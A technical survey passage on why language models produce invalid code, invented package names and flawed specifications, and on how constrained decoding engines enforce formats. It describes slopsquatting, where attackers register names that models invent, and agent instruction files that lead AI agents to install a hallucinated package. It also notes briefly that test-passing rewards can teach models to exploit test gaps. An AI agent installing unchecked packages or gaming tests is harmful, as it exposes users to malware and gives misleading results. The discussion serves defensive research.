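Many of the type errors look like ordinary code. In one program, CodeLlama stored a number in the variable `num` and then wrote `parseInt(num, 10)`, although `parseInt` expects a string. Plain JavaScript would run that line without an error. The smallest Gemma model called `split()` without an argument, which Python allows but TypeScript does not. These errors resemble the trailing comma in JSON, which is invalid there but allowed in JavaScript.

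A model can often place a semicolon correctly by looking at the nearby text. But to avoid the `parseInt` error, it has to track the type of a variable that may first appear hundreds of lines earlier. Mündler and colleagues note that context-free grammars cannot in general describe type rules like this.

When tokens were checked one by one during generation, the smallest Gemma model's first choice was acceptable 99.4% of the time. If the other 0.6% were spread evenly across tokens, 45% of 100-token programs would contain at least one unacceptable token. Software can enforce type rules during generation, but *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, 2026) found that an incomplete rule checker can reduce the number of programs that work correctly.

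### Packages that do not exist

Python and JavaScript programs usually rely on packages, which are ready-made libraries that a package manager downloads from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Package names are arbitrary, like supplier codes, so neither a parser nor a type rule can determine whether a plausible name is real.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen et al. (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. They collected package names from install commands in the code and by asking each model which packages were needed, then checked the names against registry lists. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average share of nonexistent names was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

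Many of these errors recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Top-k and top-p sampling made invented names slightly more common, probably because the invented name is often the most likely continuation.

Three of the four models examined more closely could tell real package names from their own inventions with over 75% accuracy when asked directly. This is compatible with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, which classifies strings by their probability and not by the model's answers to questions. The result suggests that some models have information about package names that they do not use while writing code.

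In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package references were invented. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.8%. Churilov extracted the names differently from Spracklen and colleagues, so the comparison with 2024 is rough, but it gives little sign of progress among the best models. The models could not look names up in a registry. Doing so would probably have prevented most of the errors.

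Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python package names they produced. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 names it produced. Retrieving relevant information and adding it to the prompt lowered the average to 11.5%.

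These rates also depend on how researchers define an invented name. Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher, mostly because he had counted the import names of real packages as invented. For example, a Python program imports the package Pillow as `PIL`, so a script that looks up every import name in the registry can report errors in correct code.

### When someone registers an invented name

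An invented package name is normally harmless because the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and installing a package can run its code immediately. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker can ask models programming questions, collect the package names they invent and publish malware under those names.

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, and 54 of them were a single edit away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of them.

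In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated scanners and mirrors also download new packages, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

Invented names can also spread through text that other models read. In January 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift`, a name that blends those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Eriksen traced them all to a single set of machine-written instruction files that people had copied without checking. After the initial traffic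 from scanners, his empty package still got one to four downloads on most days. He attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions.

Attacks seem to be uncommon so far. Of 2,282 package names that the models in Churilov's study invented, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

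The simplest defense is to check that the package exists, but once someone registers the name, that check will pass even if the package is malicious. It would be safer to check the name against a list of reviewed packages.

### Passing the tests and doing what the user wanted

When Mündler and colleagues enforced type rules during generation, the number of Qwen2.5's HumanEval programs that did not compile fell from 17 to 2, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most of the remaining failures were therefore programs that compiled but gave wrong results.

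Tests have gaps too, because they cover only selected inputs. Suppose a user wants a function that returns the longest string in a list, or the first one if several tie. A program that returns the last one instead will pass every test without a tie. Adding tests makes such mistakes more likely to be caught, unless the tests are based on the same misunderstanding as the program. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to exploit these gaps.

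A formal specification can state the intended result for every input, but someone has to write it, usually in a language with strict rules and few public examples.

### Less common languages

Models have had more trouble with compiled languages that are less common than Python. Mündler and colleagues cite a test on difficult programming problems in which 18% of the Rust programs from OpenAI's o1-mini did not compile, compared with 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In OCaml and Haskell, which have fewer public examples, 40% to 60% of the programs from each model failed to compile. These models are old, and current ones should do better.

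TLA+, which engineers use to describe how distributed systems such as databases that run on many computers should behave, is rarer still. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, say that only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public. They tested 25 open models on 26 specifications with four prompting strategies, which gave 650 outputs per strategy. A parser checked the syntax, and a model checker then explored every state that a small version of the system could reach.

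| Strategy | Outputs that parsed, of 650 | Outputs that passed the model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples, then a description | 173 | 0 |
| The same, plus guidance on each part of a specification | 162 | 56 |
| Fill in the missing middle | 92 | 0 |
| Write the second half | 80 | 0 |

The best strategy for syntax produced a parsable specification 26.6% of the time, and only the strategy with step-by-step guidance led to any passes, at 8.6%. The zero pass rates of the other three strategies are weak evidence about the models, because Bisharat and colleagues attribute them to faults in the test setup, such as a model checker that could not find the modules a specification needed. They blame such faults for 97% to 99% of the failures under these strategies, which seems too high because most of the outputs did not parse and would have failed anyway. Still, about a third of the outputs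 that parsed under step-by-step guidance also passed, and at that rate the strategy with three examples alone would have had nearly 60 passes.

The 8.6% is also a poor measure of whether the specifications describe the right behavior. Under step-by-step guidance, an invalid model checker configuration caused 110 of the 122 failures that Bisharat and colleagues break down, and missing modules caused the other 12. None came from the checker finding a violation of a required property. The counts are not fully consistent, since 56 passes and 122 failures add up to 178, more than the 162 outputs that parsed.

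Commercial models did much better than open models with the three-example strategy. GPT-5's output parsed for all 26 specifications and passed the model checker for 7. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output parsed for 24 and passed for 3. Bisharat and colleagues used only this strategy with the commercial models, so the claim that only one strategy works holds only for the open models.

Many of the syntax errors came from other notations. Models wrote the mathematical symbol ∧ instead of `/\`, ended lines with semicolons as in C or Java, and left in the backticks that mark code in chat replies. These are common in training text but invalid in TLA+. Older models specialized in code did particularly badly. Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from mainstream languages, but the models' age and size could also explain it.

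### Specifications that contradict themselves

Yang and colleagues studied specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. They gave six models the descriptions and Python solutions of the 164 HumanEval problems and asked them to write, for each problem, a logical statement of the correct relation between input and output. These problems are easy for current models to solve in Python.

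Gemini 3 Pro Preview tested each specification by trying to prove that the specification accepted the correct output for each test input. Rocq checked the proofs. Gemini also tried to prove that the specification accepted each of ten wrong outputs. A specification passed if Gemini found all the proofs for correct outputs and none for wrong ones.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Specifications that compiled | Specifications that passed |
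|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74% | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 67% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 8% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 15% | 4% |

The last column understates the quality of the specifications, because Gemini may fail to find a proof that exists. Human experts' specifications passed only 30% of the time with the same method, barely more often than Gemini's own. This problem does not affect the compile rates, which do not depend on a prover.

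Yang and colleagues classified all 156 compile failures of the three strongest models. Type mismatches accounted for 45%, often because a model mixed up natural numbers and integers, which are separate types in Rocq. Another 22% were missing imports, and 17% were recursive functions that Rocq rejected because it could not verify that they terminate. One of these functions computed each number in a sequence from the four before it. The definition was mathematically sound and the function always terminates, but Rocq rejected it because it accepts a recursive call only if the argument is visibly a smaller part of the original input.

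A specification written by Claude 4.5 Opus had the opposite problem. It compiled, but no program could satisfy it for some inputs. The task was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. The specification required that if the result appears at position i and any longest string appears at position j, then i ≤ j. In the list `["a", "a"]`, the result appears at positions 0 and 1. With i = 1 and j = 0, the rule requires 1 ≤ 0, so the specification rejects even the correct answer. It should have applied the rule only to the result's first position.

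Such an error is easy to miss. A specification that rejects every answer also rejects every wrong one, so only tests with correct answers can expose it, and those tests need to include a list with duplicates. Gemini's failure to find a proof wouldn't reveal the error either, because Gemini could also fail on a correct but difficult specification. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read the specification or prove that it contradicts itself.

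### Scarce examples, difficult rules or the training objective

Most of these errors could arise because models have seen too few examples of a language, because its rules are hard to follow, or because next-token training puts too little pressure on validity. TLA+ and Rocq are both rare and strict, so high error rates in them do not show whether rarity or strictness is the cause. The effect of next-token training is also difficult to isolate, because almost all language models start with it.

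DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 have nearly the same score on SWE-bench Verified, but 8% of DeepSeek's Rocq specifications compiled, compared with 67% of GPT-5's. Next-token training alone cannot explain such a large gap, because both models started with it. Differences in their data or post-training probably matter more. In the TypeScript experiments, models learned syntax and types from the same programs but made far more type errors than syntax errors. This suggests that a rule's difficulty matters even when examples are plentiful, though a program may also offer more opportunities for type errors.

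Better-controlled experiments would change one factor at a time:

- **Examples.** Researchers could invent a language with Python's rules but different keywords, and train copies of one model on different numbers of programs in it. If the error rate fell to the level for Python as the number rose, scarce data would be the main cause. A cheaper version would add a manual for a rare language to the prompt.
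- **Rules.** Two copies of a model could learn from equal numbers of programs in two versions of the same language, one with type rules and one without. Any difference in compile errors would come from the rules.
- **Objective.** One copy could continue next-token training on valid programs while another received a reward from a compiler for its own attempts at the same tasks. If the second copy made fewer errors after the same amount of computation, that would be evidence that next-token training had left avoidable errors.

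Invented package names need a different test, because a model can't learn from Python's rules which names exist. If the singleton argument of Kalai and colleagues is right, models should make the most errors on tasks that need packages rarely mentioned in their training data. Researchers could check this with an open model whose training data are public, by counting how often each real package appears in the data and comparing the counts with the model's error rates.

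## How constrained decoding guarantees a valid format

Constrained decoding can keep invalid tokens out of the output, regardless of why the model assigns them a high probability, without changing the model or the prompt. It guarantees a valid format under certain conditions, but it does not correct wrong values.

### The algorithm

The developer supplies a grammar or, more often, a JSON schema. The software that enforces it, often called an engine, then takes these steps:

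1. Compile the schema into a grammar for the JSON texts that the schema accepts.
2. Run a parser alongside the model to track which part of the grammar the text has reached.
3. Find every token that could come next in at least one complete valid text. The resulting list of allowed and forbidden tokens is the mask.
4. Set the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to one.
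5. Sample a token, append it, update the parser and return to step 3. Stop if the token is the end symbol, which the mask allows only when the text is complete.

Let L be the set of valid texts. Mündler and colleagues define the prefix language Lᵖ as the set of all strings that some continuation, possibly an empty one, turns into a text in L. After the text x, the mask allows a token v if xv is in Lᵖ, and its new probability is

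q(v | x) = p(v | x) / F(x)

Here F(x) is the feasible mass, the total probability the model assigned to the allowed tokens. Dividing by it leaves the relative probabilities of those tokens unchanged.

### A one-field object worked by hand

Suppose a schema accepts only an object with one field, `total`, whose value is a number. If we ignore spaces and exponents, the grammar is `{"total":`, then a number, then `}`. A number has an optional minus sign, a whole part without extra leading zeros, and optionally a decimal point followed by one or more digits. The model's vocabulary has 13 tokens: `{"`, `total`, `":`, `"`, `:`, `12`, `125`, `00`, `.`, `}`, `euros`, `Sure` and the end symbol.

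| Text so far | Allowed tokens | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `total` | `total` |
| `{"total` | `"`, `":` | `":` |
| `{"total":` | `12`, `125` | `125` |
| `{"total":125` | `12`, `125`, `00`, `.`, `}` | `.` |
| `{"total":125.` | `12`, `125`, `00` | `00` |
| `{"total":125.00` | `12`, `125`, `00`, `}` | `}` |
| `{"total":125.00}` | end | end |

In the fourth row, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark, which would begin the string "125 euros", 0.30 to `125`, and 0.05 to `12`. The feasible mass is 0.35, so after rescaling, `125` has a probability of 0.857 and `12` has 0.143. The mask has prevented a type error that the model would probably have made. In the next row, however, the mask allows `00`, which would turn the total into 12500, a valid number but the wrong total.

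### Why the output must be valid

Mündler and colleagues prove the guarantee by induction. The empty text is in Lᵖ if the schema accepts at least one text. Each added token keeps the text in Lᵖ, because the mask allows only tokens that do so. The mask allows the end symbol only after a text in L, so any output that reaches the end symbol is valid.

The model also always has an allowed token to choose, provided the vocabulary contains each character as its own token. If the text so far is complete, the end symbol is allowed. Otherwise, some valid text continues it, and the next character of that text is allowed. Without `:` in the example's vocabulary, a model that chose `"` in the third row would have had no allowed token to choose next.

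The proof doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so even an untrained model would produce valid JSON if it finished. Constrained decoding reduces the risk of a fatal token in the length formula to zero at every step, so a long file is no more likely to be invalid than a short one. This guarantee depends on three conditions.

The mask must be exact. Allowing a token it should forbid can make the output invalid, while forbidding a token it should allow prevents the model from writing some valid texts, possibly including the correct one.

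The engine must check whether a fragment can still become valid, which an ordinary parser or compiler does not report. Suppose a file name must end in `.json` and have at most eight characters. The fragment `invo` breaks neither rule yet, but the shortest name that starts with it and ends in `.json` is `invo.json`, which has nine characters. An engine that checked only for broken rules would allow `invo` and then be unable to complete a valid name.

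The output is valid only if the model has room to finish it. Most systems limit the length of an output, and an object cut off at the limit is invalid. The mask does not make the model finish in time. In the seventh row of the example, the model could keep adding digits forever. In one of Mündler and colleagues' tests, the engine blocked CodeLlama from using a nonexistent function, and the model instead wrote `.toString` followed by a chain of calls that it never finished.

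### Finite-state machines and stacks

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that Outlines, an open-source library, converts a JSON schema into a regular expression. A finite-state machine can then track the text. Because the machine has a fixed number of states, the engine can work out the allowed tokens for each state in advance and look them up during generation. This method is enough for the one-field object.

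A finite-state machine cannot fully enforce a schema that refers to itself, because tracking unlimited nesting requires a stack. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a web page whose elements can contain further elements of the same kind, to any depth. To handle such schemas, OpenAI converted them into context-free grammars.

A stack can have infinitely many different contents, so no engine can store a list of allowed tokens for each one. Checking every token at every step would be slow, because a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) found that the top entry of the stack is usually enough to decide whether a token is allowed. With the JSON grammar and the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1, only 1,134 tokens ever required checking deeper entries. Also working out what can follow each rule of the grammar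 reduced this number to 120. The engine stores the answers for all the other tokens and checks only these few during generation.

Most of the difficult tokens extend past the end of a grammar rule. A token such as `"}]` can close a string, an object and a list at once. It is valid only if the object is inside a list, which is recorded deeper in the stack. A token can also stop halfway through a number or contain only some of the bytes of a character, so XGrammar reads text byte by byte. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) also treats aligning tokens with grammar symbols as necessary for a sound mask. According to Dong and colleagues, Outlines considered only the most recent grammar symbol, so it could misjudge tokens that spanned several.

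LLGuidance, an engine developed at Microsoft Research, computes masks during generation instead of storing them. *llg go brrr* describes how the engine arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the format requires a digit and the letter "a" fails, the engine skips "an", "and" and "ant" without checking them. A fast first stage recognizes units such as strings and numbers, so the engine needs an Earley parser, which tracks all partly matched grammar rules, for only 0.1% to 1% of tokens.

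The newest approach is parser stack classification (PSC), introduced by Li, Dong and colleagues in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026). They prove that for any token, a finite-state machine can read the parser stack as a string and determine whether that stack accepts the token. PSC combines the machines for all tokens into one before generation starts. At each step, the combined machine reads the stack once and produces the complete mask, regardless of vocabulary size. PSC works only for deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow several interpretations at once, but these include most programming languages and JSON schemas.

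### How much time masking takes

Computing masks can add almost no time to generation, because the CPU can compute them while the GPU runs the model. Dong and colleagues measured 6.2 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6.3 with a JSON schema, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Without their optimizations, computing one mask took about 66 milliseconds, ten times as long as the model took per token.

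Masking can save time. In the one-field example, the text `{"total":` is fixed, so the engine can insert it without running the model for each token. When Geng and colleagues tested function-call schemas, Guidance, a Microsoft library that does this, took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 without constraints. The Outlines library was slower, taking 30.3 milliseconds per token plus 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

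Compilation time matters more when the schema keeps changing. An AI agent may have a different set of tools for every request, so it can't reuse a complete stored grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 requests with 100 randomly chosen tools each. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but 80% of the grammar parts could be reused. The XGrammar-2 system stores these parts separately. In a set of realistic tool-calling tasks, it compiled the schemas in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar needed more than 1,000. It also lets the model write freely until it names a tool, then enforces the schema for that tool. Complete function calls took at most 6% longer than without constraints.

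Speed comparisons between engines depend heavily on the test, so developers should probably test engines on their own schemas. LLGuidance's own figure is about 50 microseconds per mask, but the XGrammar-2 team measured it at more than 1,000 microseconds on one tool-calling format. Dong and colleagues report less than 40 microseconds for XGrammar on JSON. In the PSC tests, which used a different set of schemas, Li and colleagues measured about 26,000 microseconds for XGrammar, 73 for LLGuidance and 2.3 for PSC.

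PSC's speed advantage over LLGuidance is also small in many applications. Saving 70 microseconds per token hardly matters if the model needs 6 milliseconds to generate each one, though it matters more for very small models or many simultaneous requests. PSC also needs about 28 seconds to prepare each new JSON schema, and for the database language SQL it needed 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory. That preparation is worthwhile for a grammar that many people use for a long time, but not for a schema used for one request.

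### How much of JSON Schema the engines support

The guarantee applies only to rules that the engine enforces. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. The table shows how often each engine both accepted a schema and produced a valid output, as a share of all schemas in the group.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
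|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

The open engines all used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, so the unconstrained results are weak evidence about strong models. Geng and colleagues also counted compilation or generation that took more than 40 seconds as a failure, which explains most of Outlines' low scores. OpenAI's engine, which ran with OpenAI's own model, rejected 91% of the largest schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest schemas and produced valid output for only 41% of those it accepted.

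It is inconvenient when an engine rejects a schema, but more dangerous when it accepts the schema and ignores one of its rules, because the developer may not find out. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid text in 38 categories and rejected a schema in 3. Guidance allowed an invalid text in 1 category and rejected a schema in 25. Many of the researchers work for Microsoft, which released Guidance, and all these engines have changed since early 2025. Developers still need to know whether an engine rejects rules it cannot enforce or silently skips them.

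The basic algorithm seems to work well when an engine supports the rules. In the PSC tests, Li and colleagues used only schemas that a standard parser had handled correctly after they were converted to grammars. On those schemas, XGrammar, LLGuidance and PSC correctly accepted or rejected at least 99.6% of the JSON files.

### Rules beyond grammars

A mask can enforce any rule if a program can check whether a partial output can still be completed into a valid one. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Synchromesh, a 2022 system that enforced typing rules and rules about which names a program may use at a given point. Mündler and colleagues did the same for a large part of TypeScript.

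The constrained decoding engine tracks every variable and its type. After `parseInt(num`, where CodeLlama had made its type error, the engine searches for operations that turn the number into a string and finds `.toString()`. A closing parenthesis or a comma would leave `num` a number, so the engine blocks both. CodeLlama then generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

Across six models, type-aware masking reduced the number of non-compiling HumanEval programs from 292 to 94, while perfect syntax masking would have reduced it only to 259. On MBPP, type-aware masking reduced the number from 248 to 117. When the models had to repair programs that did not compile, it increased the share that then passed the tests by an average of 37% in relative terms. When they wrote new programs, it increased that share by only 3.5%, since most programs already compiled.

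These results assume an engine that covers all of TypeScript, but Mündler and colleagues' engine covers only part of it. They used masking only for programs that had failed to compile without it. In normal use, an incomplete engine would also block some correct programs. Writing a program with type-aware masking took 39% to 52% longer. Checking the whole vocabulary at each step was much too slow, so the engine sampled one token, checked only that token, and tried again if it failed. This gives the allowed tokens the same probabilities as a full mask.

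References to outside data require a lookup. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies constrained decoding to web service calls, notes that the source of the constraints depends on the application. For supplier codes, a developer could copy the registry into the schema as a list of allowed values. The model could then write only codes that exist, as long as the list was up to date.

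But enforcing a check during generation can make it useless for finding errors. If the model is about to write an unregistered supplier code, a mask would make it write some registered code instead, possibly the wrong one, whereas a registry check on the finished file would catch the mistake. The same problem affects an IBAN's check digits. In a German IBAN, 18 digits follow the check digits. Once the model has written 16 of them, at least one choice of the last two gives the required remainder of 1, because the 100 possible pairs cover all 97 remainders. If the model had miscopied an earlier digit, a mask could force such a pair and produce a different account number that passes the test. It would be better to leave the account number unmasked and test it afterwards.

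A mask cannot guarantee in general that the output is true. To block a wrong amount, the engine would need to have the right one already, and then the model would not need to supply it. A mask could require every amount to appear in the source document, but if the model swapped the prices of paper and toner, both amounts would still pass.

### What the main providers offer

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024. Its older JSON mode had made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee a particular schema. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, the 2023 model GPT-4 scored less than 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93%. The two models differed in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. Adding masking to the new model raised its score to 100%.

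OpenAI listed several exceptions. The model could refuse an unsafe request and return a refusal instead of the object. An output could reach its length limit before it was complete. The feature supported only part of JSON Schema and did not work with parallel function calls. Even in a valid object, the values could be wrong. The first request with a new schema usually took up to 10 seconds longer, and sometimes a minute. According to LLGuidance, OpenAI had switched to the LLGuidance engine by May 2025, which increased the range of supported schemas. Geng and colleagues measured OpenAI's low coverage before this change.

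Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, according to an early version of its *Structured outputs*. The feature is now generally available. The current version of *Structured outputs* lists 17 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and says that schema violations will no longer require retries. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same kind of guarantee for tool calls. Both features support only part of JSON Schema. Google also offers schema enforcement for its Gemini models, and developers who run open models can use XGrammar-2 or LLGuidance in popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang.

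### Valid outputs from small models

Small models benefit most, because they make more format errors. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without masking, 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs satisfied the schema. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all of them did. With only 14 tasks, each failure lowers a model's score by about 7 points, so the lowest score reflects 3 failures. Chavan designed the tasks by hand, and the perfect scores do not show that the engines can handle the large schemas on which they failed in JSONSchemaBench.

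Masking also corrected some of the content. Two models had written receipt prices as strings such as `"4.98"`, but they wrote the correct numbers when the mask required numbers. In the PSC tests, the schema helped far more than the general JSON grammar. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters gave exactly the right object in 28.3% of tasks without masking, 29.3% with the JSON grammar and 56.6% with the schema. On other tasks, masking can make answers less accurate, as *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports for problems that require reasoning.

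One of Chavan's tasks required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest model called only the search function, with or without masking. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. A stricter schema could have required both calls, but it would not have guaranteed a useful email. With XGrammar, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the required arguments were present.

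## How masking changes the content of the answer

Constrained decoding removes invalid outputs, but it also changes how likely the valid ones are relative to each other. An answer that was improbable under the model can become the most common one. Masking can also affect accuracy by preventing the model from reasoning before it answers.

### The probability of a valid output

At each step, masking divides the probability of the chosen token by the feasible mass F of the allowed tokens. Over a complete valid string y, these divisions multiply. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives the result as

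q(y) = p(y) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ)

Here p(y) is the string's original probability, and Fₜ is the feasible mass at step t along its path. Exact conditioning instead divides every valid string by the same number:

p(y | valid) = p(y) / Z

Sampling without a mask and discarding the invalid outputs divides each valid string's probability by Z, the total probability of all valid strings. If one valid string was twice as likely as another, it still is. Masking does not preserve these ratios, because it divides each string's probability by that string's own product of feasible masses. The feasible mass at a step is the total probability the model assigns to the tokens the mask allows. Strings with the smallest products have their probabilities raised by the largest factor.

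*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 may continue with any digits, but one that starts with 0 must be 00000, so there are 16 + 1 = 17 valid strings. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position, so every string has probability 1/32. Under exact conditioning, each valid string therefore has probability 1/17.

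With a mask, half of the outputs still start with 0, and all of these must become 00000, so 00000 has probability 1/2. The formula gives the same result, because the feasible mass along 00000 is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four. The product is 1/16, and dividing the unmasked probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. The other 16 strings have a feasible mass of 1 at every step, so they stay at 1/32.

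The same thing can happen in JSON. Suppose an insurer's schema has a status field that allows only `approved`, `rejected` and `not applicable`. The model's most likely phrase for a claim the insurer turned down is "not approved", which the schema forbids.

| Value | Model alone | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not approved` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `rejected` | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
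| `approved` | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| `not applicable` | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The mask has to allow the token `not`, because one permitted value starts with it. Only `applicable` can follow. Greedy decoding would mistakenly produce `not applicable` every time, because `not` is the most probable first token.

If masked generation always finishes, the probabilities that masking and exact conditioning give to any set of outputs differ by at most 1 − Z, the share of outputs that would be invalid without a mask. Both methods divide the model's original probability for a valid string by numbers no greater than 1 (the feasible masses for masking, Z for exact conditioning), so neither lowers it. The two distributions therefore share all the probability that the model originally gave to valid strings, and differ only in how the rest is distributed. For a model that writes valid JSON 99.9% of the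 time for a given prompt, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points.

When a model rarely writes valid text, the difference can be very large. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured it for Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of outputs, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For balanced parentheses it was 0.996, almost the maximum of 1, but without a mask only about one output in ten million would have been valid.

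### The ideal correction and its cost

An engine could reproduce exact conditioning token by token if it knew h, the probability that the model would end with a valid output if it continued without a mask. The probability of token v after the text x would be

p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

In the five-digit example, h is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 gives 1/32 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. In the insurance example, h is about 0.04 after `not`, so the correction would make that token much less likely.

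*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking gives the right probabilities at a step only if h is the same for every allowed token. This is probably almost true inside a long product description, where few words affect whether the rest of the file will be valid. In a small format, masking can badly distort the probabilities. In the paper's example, the only valid strings are `a` and `ba`, and the model starts with `b` 40% of the time but rarely continues correctly. Masking leaves the probability of starting with `b` at 40%, while exact conditioning lowers it to 6.25%.

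Computing h means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number can grow exponentially with length. Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, even if the model picks each token independently of the others. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. For JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, they could list every string, compute h exactly and remove the difference. They also estimated h by having a model complete each candidate eight times, which took about 86 model runs per token even for a format with a single kind of bracket.

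Discarding invalid outputs and trying again avoids the calculation, but it takes an average of 1/Z attempts. If half of the outputs are valid, that is only two attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 unmasked outputs satisfied their grammar, so each valid script would take about 250 attempts.

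### Approximate corrections

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Kanghee Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced **ASAp**, which starts by assuming that h is 1 everywhere. Each time it generates a masked output, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of h for that path. In the five-digit example, one output of 00000 makes the correction exact. A real vocabulary offers far more paths, and according to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, who include three of the method's inventors, ASAp can need thousands of outputs before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, its first 100 outputs were further from exact conditioning than those of ordinary masking.

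**Sequential Monte Carlo.** These methods generate several partial outputs side by side, repeatedly copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), starting with one masked output and trying to replace it several times. At each step, their program keeps an initial portion of the current output, generates a new ending under the mask and randomly accepts or rejects the result. In the variant that regenerates the whole output at each step, the acceptance probability is the new output's product of feasible masses divided by the current output's, capped at 1.

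In the five-digit example, a move away from 00000 always succeeds, while a move to it succeeds 1 time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step, 10% after three and 5.9% after ten, which is almost 1/17. In tests on small formal expressions, the estimated KL divergence from exact conditioning after ten steps of this variant was about a fifth of the value for masking. But ten steps require generating eleven outputs to get one.

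The same researchers used their outputs for fuzzing, which means automatically testing a program on many inputs. They gave a fuzzer 100 starting inputs from each method and ran it on SQLite for an hour. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of SQLite's branches with ordinary masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best MCMC variant. But that variant was not the closest to exact conditioning, so part of the gain may come from the kind of variety it produces.

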